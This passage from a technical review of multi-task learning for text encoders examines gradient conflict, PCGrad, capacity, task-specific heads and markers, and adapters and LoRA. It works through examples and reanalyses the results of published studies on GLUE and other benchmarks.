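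Capacity is a separate matter. A model lacks capacity for a set of tasks if no setting of its weights suits them all, and gradients at a single point can't settle whether such a setting exists. Consider two shared weights, x and y, with the losses

L1 = x² / 2

L2 = (x + y)² / 2

At x = 1 and y = −2, the two tasks' gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, −1), which conflict. The conflict is temporary, because joint training still reaches x = y = 0, where both losses are zero.

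The one-weight model lacks capacity because no value of t suits both tasks. Giving each task a private weight removed the harm, and joint training brought both losses to zero. The two gradients on the shared weight t still pointed in exactly opposite directions throughout that run, so their cosine stayed at −1, the maximum conflict it can measure.

### Gradient surgery

If conflicting gradients cause negative transfer, removing the conflict should improve accuracy. The best-known method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", from Yu and colleagues. At each training step, it does the following:

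1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. Wherever the dot product with g_j is negative, remove the part of g_i that points against g_j:

 g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j

3. Add up the adjusted gradients and update the weights.

For g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.5 and the squared lengths are 1 and 1.25. The projected gradients are

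g1′ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

g2′ = (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

Their sum is (0.8, 1.4), while plain addition gives (0.5, 1). The table shows how fast each update lowers the two losses for a small step.

| Update | Length | Fall in L1 | Fall in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| PCGrad (0.8, 1.4) | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PCGrad, shortened to the plain sum's length | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

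PCGrad's apparent advantage on both tasks comes mainly from its longer step. Its update differs in direction by only about three degrees from the update without projection. When the two are scaled to the same length, PCGrad does slightly better on task 1 and slightly worse on task 2. A higher learning rate would have had much the same effect as the projection. Adam, the usual optimiser for encoders, largely cancels differences in gradient length, which leaves mainly the small change in direction.

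Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", because the plain sum is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They argue that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A full-sized step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients. They prove for two tasks that a PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than a plain one if the conflict, the curvature and the step size are all large enough.

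Projection can't reconcile incompatible goals. Suppose joint training of the one-weight model starts at t = 0.9, where the gradients are −0.1 and 1.9. Because they point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero and training stops there, with losses of 0.005 and 1.805. Training on the plain sum of the gradients would continue to t = 0, where both losses are 0.5, lowering the total from 1.81 to 1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that PCGrad can stop this way but consider it unlikely in practice, because gradients from small random batches are rarely exactly opposed.

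With three or more tasks, the result also depends on the order of the projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad needs a random order to work well, and suggests for this reason that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

The original tests of PCGrad covered image tasks and simulated robots, but no text. PCGrad raised success rates in those tests by more than 30 percentage points in some cases. In the Samsung study of small encoders, it improved results by at most 0.2 points.

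### Special optimisers against a plain sum

Two studies from 2022 suggest that many of the gains from PCGrad and similar methods came from weak baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these optimisers with minimising the plain sum of the task losses, on three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks. Every method had the same standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout and a penalty on large weights, and none of the optimisers consistently beat the plain sum.

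The special optimisers can also be far slower, since most need a separate gradient for each task. On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 attributes of a face, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as training on the plain sum of the task losses. On 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or either of two other methods.

Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the task losses at every step. In the worked example, the sum (0.8, 1.4) equals 1.5 g1 + 1.4 g2, so PCGrad gives the tasks weights of 1.5 and 1.4, while the plain sum gives each a weight of 1. With more than two tasks, the random order also makes the weights vary randomly.

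They suggest that this variation helps by reducing overfitting and that conflict has little to do with the benefit. When they removed dropout and the weight penalty on CelebA, the special optimisers overfitted later than the plain sum, an effect similar to adding a weight penalty to the plain sum. Stopping the plain sum early was enough to match them. Even without dropout or the weight penalty, the plain sum rapidly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum, which is evidence against the idea that conflict was holding it back.

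In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion. Their experiments included text, though the task was translation. They trained small models to translate English into both French and Chinese, which they expected to interfere strongly. They first trained with fixed mixes, from 10% to 90% French, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. This gives a trade-off curve, along which one language can improve only if the other gets worse. PCGrad and the other special optimisers all landed on the curve, so the right fixed mix could match each of them.

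When English–French, with 41 million examples, shared a model with English–Romanian, which had 0.6 million, a fixed mix of about 30 to 70 gave the best result for both languages. The special optimisers settled on nearly equal weights and generalised considerably worse. GLUE has a similar imbalance, with MNLI far larger than RTE.

Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues found that shifting this grid changed the best score with a standard deviation six to seven times as large as changing the random seed did. A method can therefore look better across many seeds only because the method it is compared with was tested on an unlucky set of learning rates. Consistent with this, published error rates on CelebA range from 8.7% to 10.0% for both the plain sum and PCGrad.

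Neither study tested text classification, so removing conflict may still help there. But given their results, any claim that it helps should rest on a comparison with the plain sum of task losses, tuned with its own search over learning rates, regularisation and task weights.

### Conflict and test accuracy

The dot-product formula describes the loss on the data that produced the gradients, which is normally the training data. Test accuracy also depends on overfitting, so a task might do worse on the training data and still do better on new examples. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) tested for this in five settings, four with images and one with GLUE.

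The researchers recorded each task's training loss and test accuracy after every pass over the data, then compared joint and separate models at the same training loss. Accuracy differed even at equal loss, so the harm from joint training did not come only from preventing the loss from falling far enough. Wherever joint training clearly helped or harmed a task, the gap in accuracy appeared early, while the loss was still high, and usually persisted. The joint models generally ended with a higher training loss, including on tasks where they were more accurate.

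Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on GLUE with one head per task, using three seeds and a search over learning rates and batch sizes. The joint model gained about seven points on RTE, two on MRPC and one on SST-2. The only clear loss was about one point on STS-B, the regression task. No classification task lost a significant amount, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' results for BERT-Large. This makes negative transfer difficult to study on GLUE.

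They also checked whether joint training harms tasks by leading them to sharper regions of the loss. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset that they split into 20 tasks, joint training led to sharper regions both for tasks it helped and for tasks it harmed. Two related measures didn't distinguish the two groups either. Flatness doesn't explain these differences in transfer, though it may help explain forgetting, as Mehta and colleagues argue.

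The direct test of conflict used only CIFAR-100. For each of three target tasks, Mueller and colleagues drew random sets of partner tasks, for a total of 2 to 20 tasks per model. They measured the cosine similarity between the target task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients. Lower similarity was associated with a sharper loss and noisier gradients, but had almost no relation to test accuracy. For fish classification, the partner set with the lowest similarity gave the highest accuracy.

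A low value of this measure can simply mean that there are many tasks, even if none of them conflict. If K tasks have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine between any one gradient and their sum is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. The measure still captures how far the joint update departs from the update for the target task alone, but that departure didn't predict accuracy either.

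Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *ForkMerge* with a more controlled experiment. They made single joint updates to a partly trained image classifier, always from the same starting weights, and varied how much the partner tasks counted. They found no strong link between the gradients' cosine similarity and the change in validation accuracy, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed. They then replaced the partner tasks with a penalty on large weights. The penalty's gradient can also oppose the task's gradient, yet such penalties often improve accuracy because they limit overfitting.

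The weight given to the partner tasks mattered more. Jiang and colleagues distinguish weak negative transfer, which a better weight could avoid, from strong negative transfer, which occurs at every positive weight. Many published performance drops, including the ten points that the all-task DistilRoBERTa lost on MNLI, were measured at only one weighting, so they may be weak negative transfer.

Capacity looks more promising as an explanation. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Bejnordi (2023) trained image models of different widths and depths on pairs of tasks or domains, and compared each with a model of the same size trained on one dataset. Joint training tended to do better against this baseline as models grew. For photographs paired with sketches, it went from hurting performance to improving it. Gradient conflict hardly changed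 with model size. If measured conflict stays about the same while the harm disappears, it can't be what determines the harm. The experiments used two or three seeds per setting and no text. The link is less well studied in language models, and *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) calls it "still poorly understood".

### A gain from projection on GLUE

The best evidence for the conflict explanation in text classification is a small study from January 2026. In *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze RoBERTa-base and trained rank-8 LoRA modules on MNLI, QQP and SST-2. Their method, Ortho-LoRA, applies PCGrad's projection to a module that all three tasks share. It projects the gradients of the module's two matrices separately, so it can handle tasks whose gradients conflict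 for one matrix but not the other.

| Training | MNLI | QQP (F1) | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRA for each task | 87.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| One shared LoRA, plain sum | 85.9 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 88.4 |
| One shared LoRA, projected gradients | 87.1 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 89.6 |

Sharing one model across tasks lowered scores by 1.5 points on average, and projection recovered 1.2 of those points, or 80%. The paper's table doesn't support the 95% recovery given in its abstract. The recovery was 80% on MNLI, 87.5% on QQP and 78.6% on SST-2. Training with projection took 1.4 times as long as with the plain sum.

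Yang and colleagues reason that a low rank leaves the tasks little room to avoid each other. They varied the rank of the shared module to test this:

| Rank | Plain sum | Projected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 0.7 |

Increasing the rank from 4 to 32 raised the plain sum's score by 1.4 points, slightly more than projection did at any rank. This suggests that part of the loss from sharing comes from a lack of capacity. The main comparison also gives the shared model fewer weights, because three separate modules of rank 8 have as many weights as one module of rank 24. Based on the scores at ranks 16 and 32, a shared module of rank 24 would probably reach about 89.0 or 89.1. So at equal size, sharing would lower the score by roughly 0.8 or 0.9 points, and the other 0.6 or 0.7 points of the loss come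 from the shared model's smaller module.

Even this estimate is uncertain, because the paper reports results for separate modules only at rank 8. If separate modules also improve with rank, the gap at rank 32 is larger than it looks. Khan's experiment with BERT-base and eight GLUE tasks adds to the doubt, since raising the rank of a shared module from 2 to 64 hardly helped.

The paper reports no random seeds or error bars, and every method used the same learning rate. SST-2's validation set has only 872 sentences, so the 1.1-point gain there amounts to about ten more sentences classified correctly. The gains on MNLI and QQP are too large to be sampling noise, but they could disappear if the plain sum were given a better learning rate or different task weights. Xin and colleagues found that such choices matter much more than seeds. Yang and colleagues also published no gradient cosines, so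 readers can't check whether conflict was common in these runs or whether it was worse at low rank.

More capacity doesn't always reduce negative transfer. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a LoRA method that adds rank on a fixed schedule while a generative model trains on two domains. When the domains conflicted severely, negative transfer was much worse than with ordinary LoRA. When the conflict was milder, the two methods performed about the same. The extra rank may have given the second domain more room to overwrite the first, so capacity and conflict may not be separate causes.

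### An experiment to separate the explanations

A convincing experiment on text would start with classification tasks that lose accuracy when they share an encoder, then change one possible cause at a time. It would also test undertraining and poor tuning, since either could explain the large drop in accuracy on MNLI in the DistilRoBERTa study.

| Possible cause | Change | Expected result if the cause matters |
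|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Train the joint model for longer | The gap to separate models shrinks |
| Poor tuning | Search learning rates and task weights for every method | The gap shrinks without any projection |
| Lack of capacity | Use larger encoders, each compared with separate models of the same size | The gap shrinks even if the cosines stay the same |
| Gradient conflict | Project the gradients | The gap shrinks more than with a control that ignores conflict |

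The control in the last row is important because projection also changes the task weights. A researcher could record the weights that PCGrad implies at each step, such as 1.5 and 1.4 in the worked example, and apply them in shuffled order to a plain sum of the gradients. The weights would then vary as much as they do under PCGrad, but regardless of where the gradients conflict. If the control did as well as PCGrad, the benefit would come from the weights or their randomness.

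The gradients should come from large batches, because noise in small ones can hide a real conflict. They should also come from several points in training, because Mueller and colleagues saw differences appear early. The experiment also needs many seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, reliably detecting a difference of 0.6 points, half the gain that Yang and colleagues report, takes about 45 seeds per method.

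*EEG-HealthLLM* (2026) uses part of this design in another field. It adapts a language model to five health assessments based on recordings of brain activity, with one shared LoRA module. After finding that sharing helped on average but not on every task, the researchers measured the cosines between the tasks' gradients. They then froze the shared module and trained a small private one for each task, to see whether extra capacity would recover the lost performance. They found no evidence that excessive conflict or a lack of private capacity was the main cause of the loss in performance, and suspect more complex interactions between the tasks.

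## Tests of task-specific heads and task markers

Researchers can separate tasks within a shared model by using task-specific heads or task markers instead of adjusting gradients. Giving each task its own classification head stops the tasks' labels from competing, but joint training can still lower accuracy because every task updates the same encoder. A task marker, which identifies an input's task, is essential when tasks share an output layer and have similar inputs. Adding one to a model that already has separate heads has mostly produced small gains.

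### Four ways to get a label

Suppose one model has to judge both the sentiment and the grammar of "This film bored me". The table lists four common designs.

| Design | How the model knows the task | What the tasks share |
|---|---|---|
| One head per task | The program sends the text's vector to the right head | The encoder |
| One output layer over all labels | It has to guess from the text | The encoder and the output layer |
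| Shared text decoder, which writes out the label | From a marker in the input, such as "cola sentence:" | Everything |
| Marker inside the encoder, usually with separate heads | A learned vector for each task alters the computation | Most of the encoder |

With separate heads, an example from task k gets the scores z = W_k h. Let p be the list of predicted probabilities and y a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The gradients of the loss are

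for the task's own head W_k: (p − y) hᵀ

for any other head W_j: 0

for the text's vector h: W_kᵀ (p − y)

Because the gradient for the other tasks' heads is zero, training on one task can't lower another task's label scores through the head, the way training on Yahoo lowered the AG News scores. But the last gradient still passes into the encoder for every task. In sequential training, the encoder's vectors can also change so that an old head no longer fits them, as the probing studies found.

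A single output layer doesn't always hurt performance. On the five-dataset benchmark, joint training with one layer of 33 labels did as well as separate models. News stories, reviews and encyclopedia entries are easy to tell apart, so the model can infer the relevant labels from the text. It couldn't do that for the film sentence, because nothing in the sentence indicates whether the task is to classify sentiment or grammar.

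A task marker in the input lets the encoder produce a different vector for each task, but then the encoder has to process the same text once per task. With separate heads alone, it processes the text only once.

Adding a task vector e to the text's representation h just before a linear head with weights W has a limited effect, because the scores become W(h + e) = Wh + We. The extra term We is the same for every text, so it only shifts each label's score by a fixed amount, which a head with its own constant term can already do. A marker can change how the model processes a text only if it acts before a nonlinear layer or rescales the network's weights.

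### T5 with separate heads and with text decoders

The most detailed comparison of these designs is *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned a small T5 on GLUE without WNLI, using three seeds, and tested on the official validation sets. They trained one joint model with a linear head per task, one with a text decoder per task, and one with a single shared decoder and task markers. The table gives the scores on the seven classification tasks.

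| Dataset | Heads: separate models | Heads: joint | Text: separate models | Text: joint, decoder per task | Text: joint, shared decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.3 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| QQP | 88.7 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 86.3 |
| SST-2 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| CoLA | 36.2 | 30.3 | 36.3 | 28.6 | 35.1 |
| MRPC | 80.8 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
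| RTE | 61.3 | 65.0 | 59.3 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Mean | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

Separate heads did not prevent negative transfer. Joint training lowered scores on MNLI and QNLI by about two points each and on CoLA by six, while RTE and MRPC improved. This is the familiar pattern in which joint training helps small datasets that are closely related to others in the mix and hurts CoLA.

The main result of *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, an average loss of nearly 2.5% from joint training in both settings, is based on wrong averages. The averages cover the seven tasks plus STS-B and a second MNLI test set. For separate models, the printed averages are 78.1 with heads and 77.6 with text output, but the scores average 77.1 and 74.5. The joint averages, 76.2 with heads and 75.6 with a shared decoder, are correct. Joint training therefore lowered the average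 by 0.9 points with separate heads and raised it by 1.0 with a shared decoder. The conference version has the same errors.

The shared decoder's apparent advantage over separate decoders in the corrected figures may come from the starting weights. When Mueller, Andrews and Dredze started the separate decoders from random weights instead of pre-trained ones, the CoLA score rose from 28.6 to 38.3 and the average over the seven tasks was 76.0, the same as with the shared decoder. Sharing the decoder therefore seems to matter little in itself.

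The choice of partner tasks mattered more. The researchers also trained T5 on DecaNLP, a collection that combines MNLI and SST-2 with tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. With separate heads, joint training raised MNLI from 80.4 to 81.2 and SST-2 from 88.7 to 90.9. The same kind of model had lost accuracy on MNLI when trained jointly on GLUE. GLUE may be a harder mix for MNLI because it contains several other tasks that require different judgements about pairs of sentences, but the researchers didn't test this.

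A larger T5, trained with five seeds, lost less on average but not on MNLI. With separate heads, its average fell by only 0.1 points, while MNLI dropped from 85.0 to 82.5. (The printed averages show a gain of 1.2 points, again because the one for separate models is wrong.)

The head design also had almost no effect on gradient conflict in the encoder. The cosines between the tasks' gradients followed much the same course in all three designs. The differences in gradient size between tasks varied with the design, but they did not predict which tasks lost accuracy.

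### Removing the marker and reusing labels

In a model with a shared decoder, only the marker explicitly identifies the task. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze compared three versions of this model: one with no marker, one with a short fixed marker, and one with instructions drawn at random from four to seven wordings per task.

| Dataset | No marker | Fixed marker | Varied instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
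| MNLI | 76.7 | 79.0 | 77.2 |
| QQP | 86.9 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| QNLI | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| SST-2 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CoLA | 29.6 | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| MRPC | 83.5 | 85.2 | 80.0 |
| RTE | 51.0 | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| Mean | 71.9 | 76.0 | 74.1 |

Without a marker, the average fell by four points. (The paper prints an average of 51.0 for this version over all nine scores. That is the RTE score repeated, and the true average is 69.7.)

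Performance on RTE fell most, to about chance, probably because its inputs look like MNLI's. Both tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, but RTE's labels are "entailment" and "not entailment", while MNLI's are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". A model that mistakes an RTE pair for an MNLI pair might answer "neutral", which is always wrong for RTE. Performance on SST-2 hardly changed, since film reviews are easy to recognise. Most of the marker's benefit here may therefore come from selecting the right labels, which separate heads do automatically.

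The model did worse with the varied instructions than with the fixed markers, even though the instructions described the tasks more fully. The researchers suggest that, with so few tasks, several wordings per task may confuse the model about which task it is doing.

They also replaced the label words with single letters. In one version, every label had its own letter. In another, the tasks reused the same letters, so one letter might stand for "positive" in one task and "not equivalent" in another, and the decoder had to learn unrelated meanings for the same output. Accuracy tended to be higher when the labels overlapped less, although the conflict between gradients in the decoder didn't change.

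### Six tasks with the same labels

Sharing labels may help when they mean the same thing in every task. Rokon, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce*, trained ModernBERT on six tasks at Walmart. In each task, the model classifies a pair, such as a search query and a product, as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. One joint model had a text marker and a single shared head, another had a head per task and no marker, and a third added two private layers for each task between the encoder and that task's head.

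| Task | Training examples | Separate models | Marker, shared head | Separate heads | Heads and private layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and product | 404,000 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Product and product type | 388,000 | 86.1 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Two products | 378,000 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Two queries | 143,000 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Query and product type | 34,000 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 60.2 |
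| Two product types | 14,000 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Mean | | 82.2 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |

Among the jointly trained models, the one with a task marker and a shared head performed best on every task, with the largest margin on the smallest task. A separate head for that task learns only from its 14,000 examples, while a shared head also learns from the other tasks' examples what counts as "partially relevant".

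This explanation is uncertain because the designs were also trained differently. The marker model used batches of 16, inputs of up to 128 tokens and ten passes over the data. The other two used batches of 64, inputs of up to 64 tokens and up to 50 passes with early stopping. Those two had the same settings, so the comparison between them is cleaner, and it shows that private layers on top of the encoder added almost nothing.

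Joint training lowered accuracy on the query-product task in all three designs. Rokon and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, with gains on smaller tasks reducing accuracy on the largest. But accuracy rose on two other tasks that are nearly as large. The query-product task is also the only one whose labels come directly from human annotators. The researchers derived the other labels from these, using rules based on similarity scores and product categories. Learning those rules may have made the joint model match human judgement less closely.

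The paper also overstates the overall benefit. It reports an accuracy of 85.7% for the separate models over all test examples, but their scores on the six tasks imply 88.0%. The marker model's 89.3% is therefore a gain of about 1.2 points, not 3.5.

Generative models depended far more on the task marker. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2's score fell from 87.1% to 55.6% when separate heads replaced the marker, and recovered to 88.0% with private layers. The researchers didn't tune the learning rate for the version that failed and describe the result as a training collapse, so the drop is weak evidence about interference between tasks.

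### Adding markers to separate heads

Researchers can test whether a marker does more than select the labels by adding one to a model that already has separate heads. *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness* (Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina, 2023) did this for detecting sexism, toxic language and hate speech in Spanish. It tested two kinds of marker with BETO, a Spanish version of BERT.

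The first, task-aware input, adds a description such as "Sexism detection" to the text. The second, a task embedding, leaves the encoder alone and puts a small block of one to three layers between it and the heads. The block receives the text's vector h and a list with a 1 in the position of the current task and 0 elsewhere. If the two go in side by side, its first layer computes

ReLU(Ah + b_k)

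where b_k is an offset for task k and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If one entry of Ah is 2, an offset of −3 switches it off for one task, while an offset of 1 gives 3 for another. The heads can thus receive different vectors even though the encoder has processed the text only once.

The table gives the scores of separate models and of models trained on all three tasks. The first number in each cell comes from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. The second comes from the official test set.

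| Model | Sexism (accuracy) | Toxic language (F1) | Hate speech (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 78.9 / 79.0 | 64.0 / 62.0 | 84.6 / 76.4 |
| Joint, separate heads only | 79.9 / 77.5 | 63.4 / 62.9 | 84.2 / 77.3 |
| Joint, task-aware input | 80.0 / 79.2 | 65.0 / 62.9 | 98.0 / 78.2 |
| Joint, task embedding | 80.1 / 80.2 | 65.9 / 63.3 | 98.8 / 78.9 |

The plain joint model had little negative transfer to remove. In cross-validation, it scored at most 0.6 points below the separate models, within the margins of error of about one point. Its largest drop was 1.5 points, for sexism on the official test set, where the margin of error is 1.7. The task embedding beat the plain joint model in every comparison, which suggests a real benefit, but most of the gains are under three points.

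The exception is the jump in the hate speech score from 84.2 to 98.8, which is hard to believe. The marker is identical for hateful and harmless texts, so the model can't infer the label from it, and the gain on the official test set was only 1.6 points. A flaw in the cross-validation, such as test texts being included in the training data, seems more likely. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues also trained for 15 passes over the data and kept the model from the pass that scored best on the task's official metric, but they describe no separate validation data for this choice. If they used the test scores, all the results are somewhat too high.

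Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found an even smaller gain in *SURGELLM*, where they gave RoBERTa separate heads for four tasks, including SST-2 and spotting text written by a language model. Adding a prefix with the task's name and 16 features, mostly word and punctuation counts, raised the average F1 score from 90.4 to 90.6. This gain might come from the counts rather than the task's name.

### Encoders that change with the task

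A marker can also act throughout the encoder. In CA-MTL, the method that Pilault, El hattami and Pal (2020), in *Conditionally Adaptive Multi-Task Learning*, introduced, each task has a learned vector z. Small functions γ and β turn it into a scale and an offset for shared weights:

W_task = γ(z) W + β(z)

CA-MTL adjusts features according to the task in several parts of the network, so one set of weights can amplify a feature for sentiment and suppress it for grammar. It also adds a task-dependent term to the attention scores, which determine how much each token's vector draws on the others. Each task keeps its own head, the lower half of the encoder stays frozen, and the model is only 12% larger than a single BERT.

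On the GLUE development sets, plain joint training of a half-frozen BERT-base averaged 80.6. Adding task-dependent attention raised the average to 82.4, and adding the other task-dependent modules raised it to 83.1. A new sampling method, which favours examples the model is unsure about, raised it to 84.0. The task-dependent parts account for 2.5 of the 3.4 points gained, but some of that could come from the extra weights, because the comparison didn't test the same modules without task vectors. All the runs used a single seed.

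On the GLUE test set, BERT-base averaged 79.6 with separate models, 79.9 with plain joint training and 80.9 with CA-MTL. As usual, RTE accounts for most of the gain over separate models. Without RTE, the averages are 81.3, 80.3 and 81.5, so CA-MTL appears to recover the full point that plain joint training loses relative to separate models.

However, much of this recovery depends on an odd MNLI score. CA-MTL scored 85.9 on the MNLI test set but only 82.7 on the development set. Both sets have nearly 10,000 examples, so chance can't explain the gap. Replacing the MNLI test scores with the development scores would lower CA-MTL's average without RTE to 80.7, which would recover less than half of the lost point.

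Pilault and colleagues then trained BERT-Large on 24 tasks at once, with these development scores:

| Tasks | Separate models | Plain joint | CA-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 84.5 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| SuperGLUE | 68.9 | 72.1 | 74.1 |
| Reading comprehension (six datasets) | 79.7 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 54.1 | 42.2 | 49.0 |

CA-MTL matched or beat separate models on 17 of the 24 tasks, compared with 9 for plain joint training. Named entity recognition still lost five points, which Pilault and colleagues attributed to too little training. CA-MTL also used the new sampling method while plain joint training drew tasks at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the markers. The markers might have helped less against a better-tuned baseline, since BAM's plain joint BERT-Large lost almost nothing on GLUE.

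Task markers inside the network may help more as the number of tasks grows. *MultiTab* (2025), which studies tabular data, not text, reports that giving each task its own token made little difference with two tasks but clearly helped with eight.

### Interference through the shared layers

*Lightweight Ranking Heads* (2026) describes a recommender system that attaches small heads for new tasks to an existing network and normally blocks their gradients from reaching the shared layers. When the gradients were let through, the main heads got worse, especially those with more training data. Every task had its own head in both versions, so separate heads did not prevent the harm, which must have come through the shared layers.

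Blocking the gradients also makes it possible to add a classification task to a finished encoder without reducing accuracy on the old tasks, because the encoder and the old heads don't change. Accuracy on the new task may be lower than with full fine-tuning, however, because its head uses vectors trained for other purposes. Sun and colleagues saw such a loss when they used BERT's vectors as fixed features for IMDb. A compromise is to give each task a few trainable weights inside the encoder. *Multi-Task Pre-Finetuning of Lightweight Transformer Encoders for Text Classification and NER* does this with LoRA modules.

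## Tests of adapters and low-rank updates

When each task has its own small module inside a frozen encoder, training on one task can't harm another, and accuracy usually drops by less than a point. But the tasks can't help each other, and most designs that allow some sharing between them also bring back some interference. LoRA is also reputed to reduce forgetting when a single module is trained on one task after another. The main test of this with BERT is weak evidence, because the LoRA model seems to have learned almost nothing and so had little to forget.

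### How the modules work

An adapter is a pair of small layers that adjusts the encoder's vectors as they pass through. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, proposed the best-known version for text encoders. It compresses a vector x from d numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to x:

adapter(x) = x + U f(Dx)

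D has m rows and d columns, and U has d rows and m columns. Including constant terms, an adapter has 2md + d + m weights. Each encoder layer contains two adapters, so BERT-base, with d = 768 and 12 layers, has 24 adapters. With m = 64, they have 2.4 million weights in total, or about 2% of the encoder. The adapter weights start near zero, so an untrained adapter passes x on almost unchanged.

LoRA's pairs of small matrices add no new layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, define the output of a weight matrix with such a pair as

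output = W0 x + (α/r) BAx

If the frozen matrix W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the module's effect. Each pair of B and A has r(d + k) weights. Researchers commonly adapt two matrices per layer, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism. In BERT-base with r = 8, this takes 24 × 8 × (768 + 768) = 294,912 weights, or about 0.3% of the encoder. B starts at zero, so the encoder's output is unchanged before training.

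After training, an engineer can add the LoRA product to W0, so the encoder runs at its original speed. Adapters remain as extra layers, and they made GPT-2 Medium 21% to 30% slower when Hu and colleagues ran it on one short text at a time. However, an encoder with a merged LoRA module handles only one task at a time. Adapters and LoRA modules both change the vectors inside the encoder, so a text that needs labels for eight tasks takes eight passes, as it does with task markers in the input.

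A low-rank update can change every weight in a matrix, though the rank restricts the pattern of the changes. For example, if B is a column with the entries 1 and 2, and A is a row with the entries 3 and 1, their product has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), which changes all four weights of a 2 × 2 matrix. The equation therefore does not prevent a LoRA module from overwriting what it learned on an earlier task.

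### One module per task

The one-weight model from earlier shows why separate modules prevent forgetting. If the shared weight t stays frozen at 0 and only the private weights train, b1 moves to 1 and b2 to −1. Both losses reach zero whichever task is trained first, and neither task can change the other's answer. In an encoder, accuracy on an old task likewise stays the same after its module finishes training, provided that the program selects the right module. Accuracy can suffer only if a small module fits its task less well than full fine-tuning would.

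Houlsby and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning on 26 text classification tasks, counting MNLI twice and including the regression task STS-B. On GLUE, adapters in BERT-Large came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning, and each task added new weights equal to 3.6% of the encoder's. One frozen copy of BERT-Large with nine sets of adapters takes up 1.3 times the space of the original model, compared with nine times for nine fully fine-tuned copies.

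Later studies repeated the comparison. In *AdapterFusion*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020) trained adapters for 16 datasets, including IMDb, MNLI and several tests of commonsense reasoning. In *Parameter-efficient Multi-task Fine-tuning for Transformers via Shared Hypernetworks*, Karimi Mahabadi, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) used two sizes of T5. The table gives average scores.

| Study | Model and tasks | Full fine-tuning | One module per task |
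|---|---|---|---|
| Houlsby and colleagues | BERT-Large, GLUE | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Houlsby and colleagues | BERT-base, 17 other tasks | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Pfeiffer and colleagues | BERT-base, 16 tasks | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, GLUE (LoRA) | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | T5-base, GLUE | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | T5-small, GLUE | 82.1 | 79.5 |

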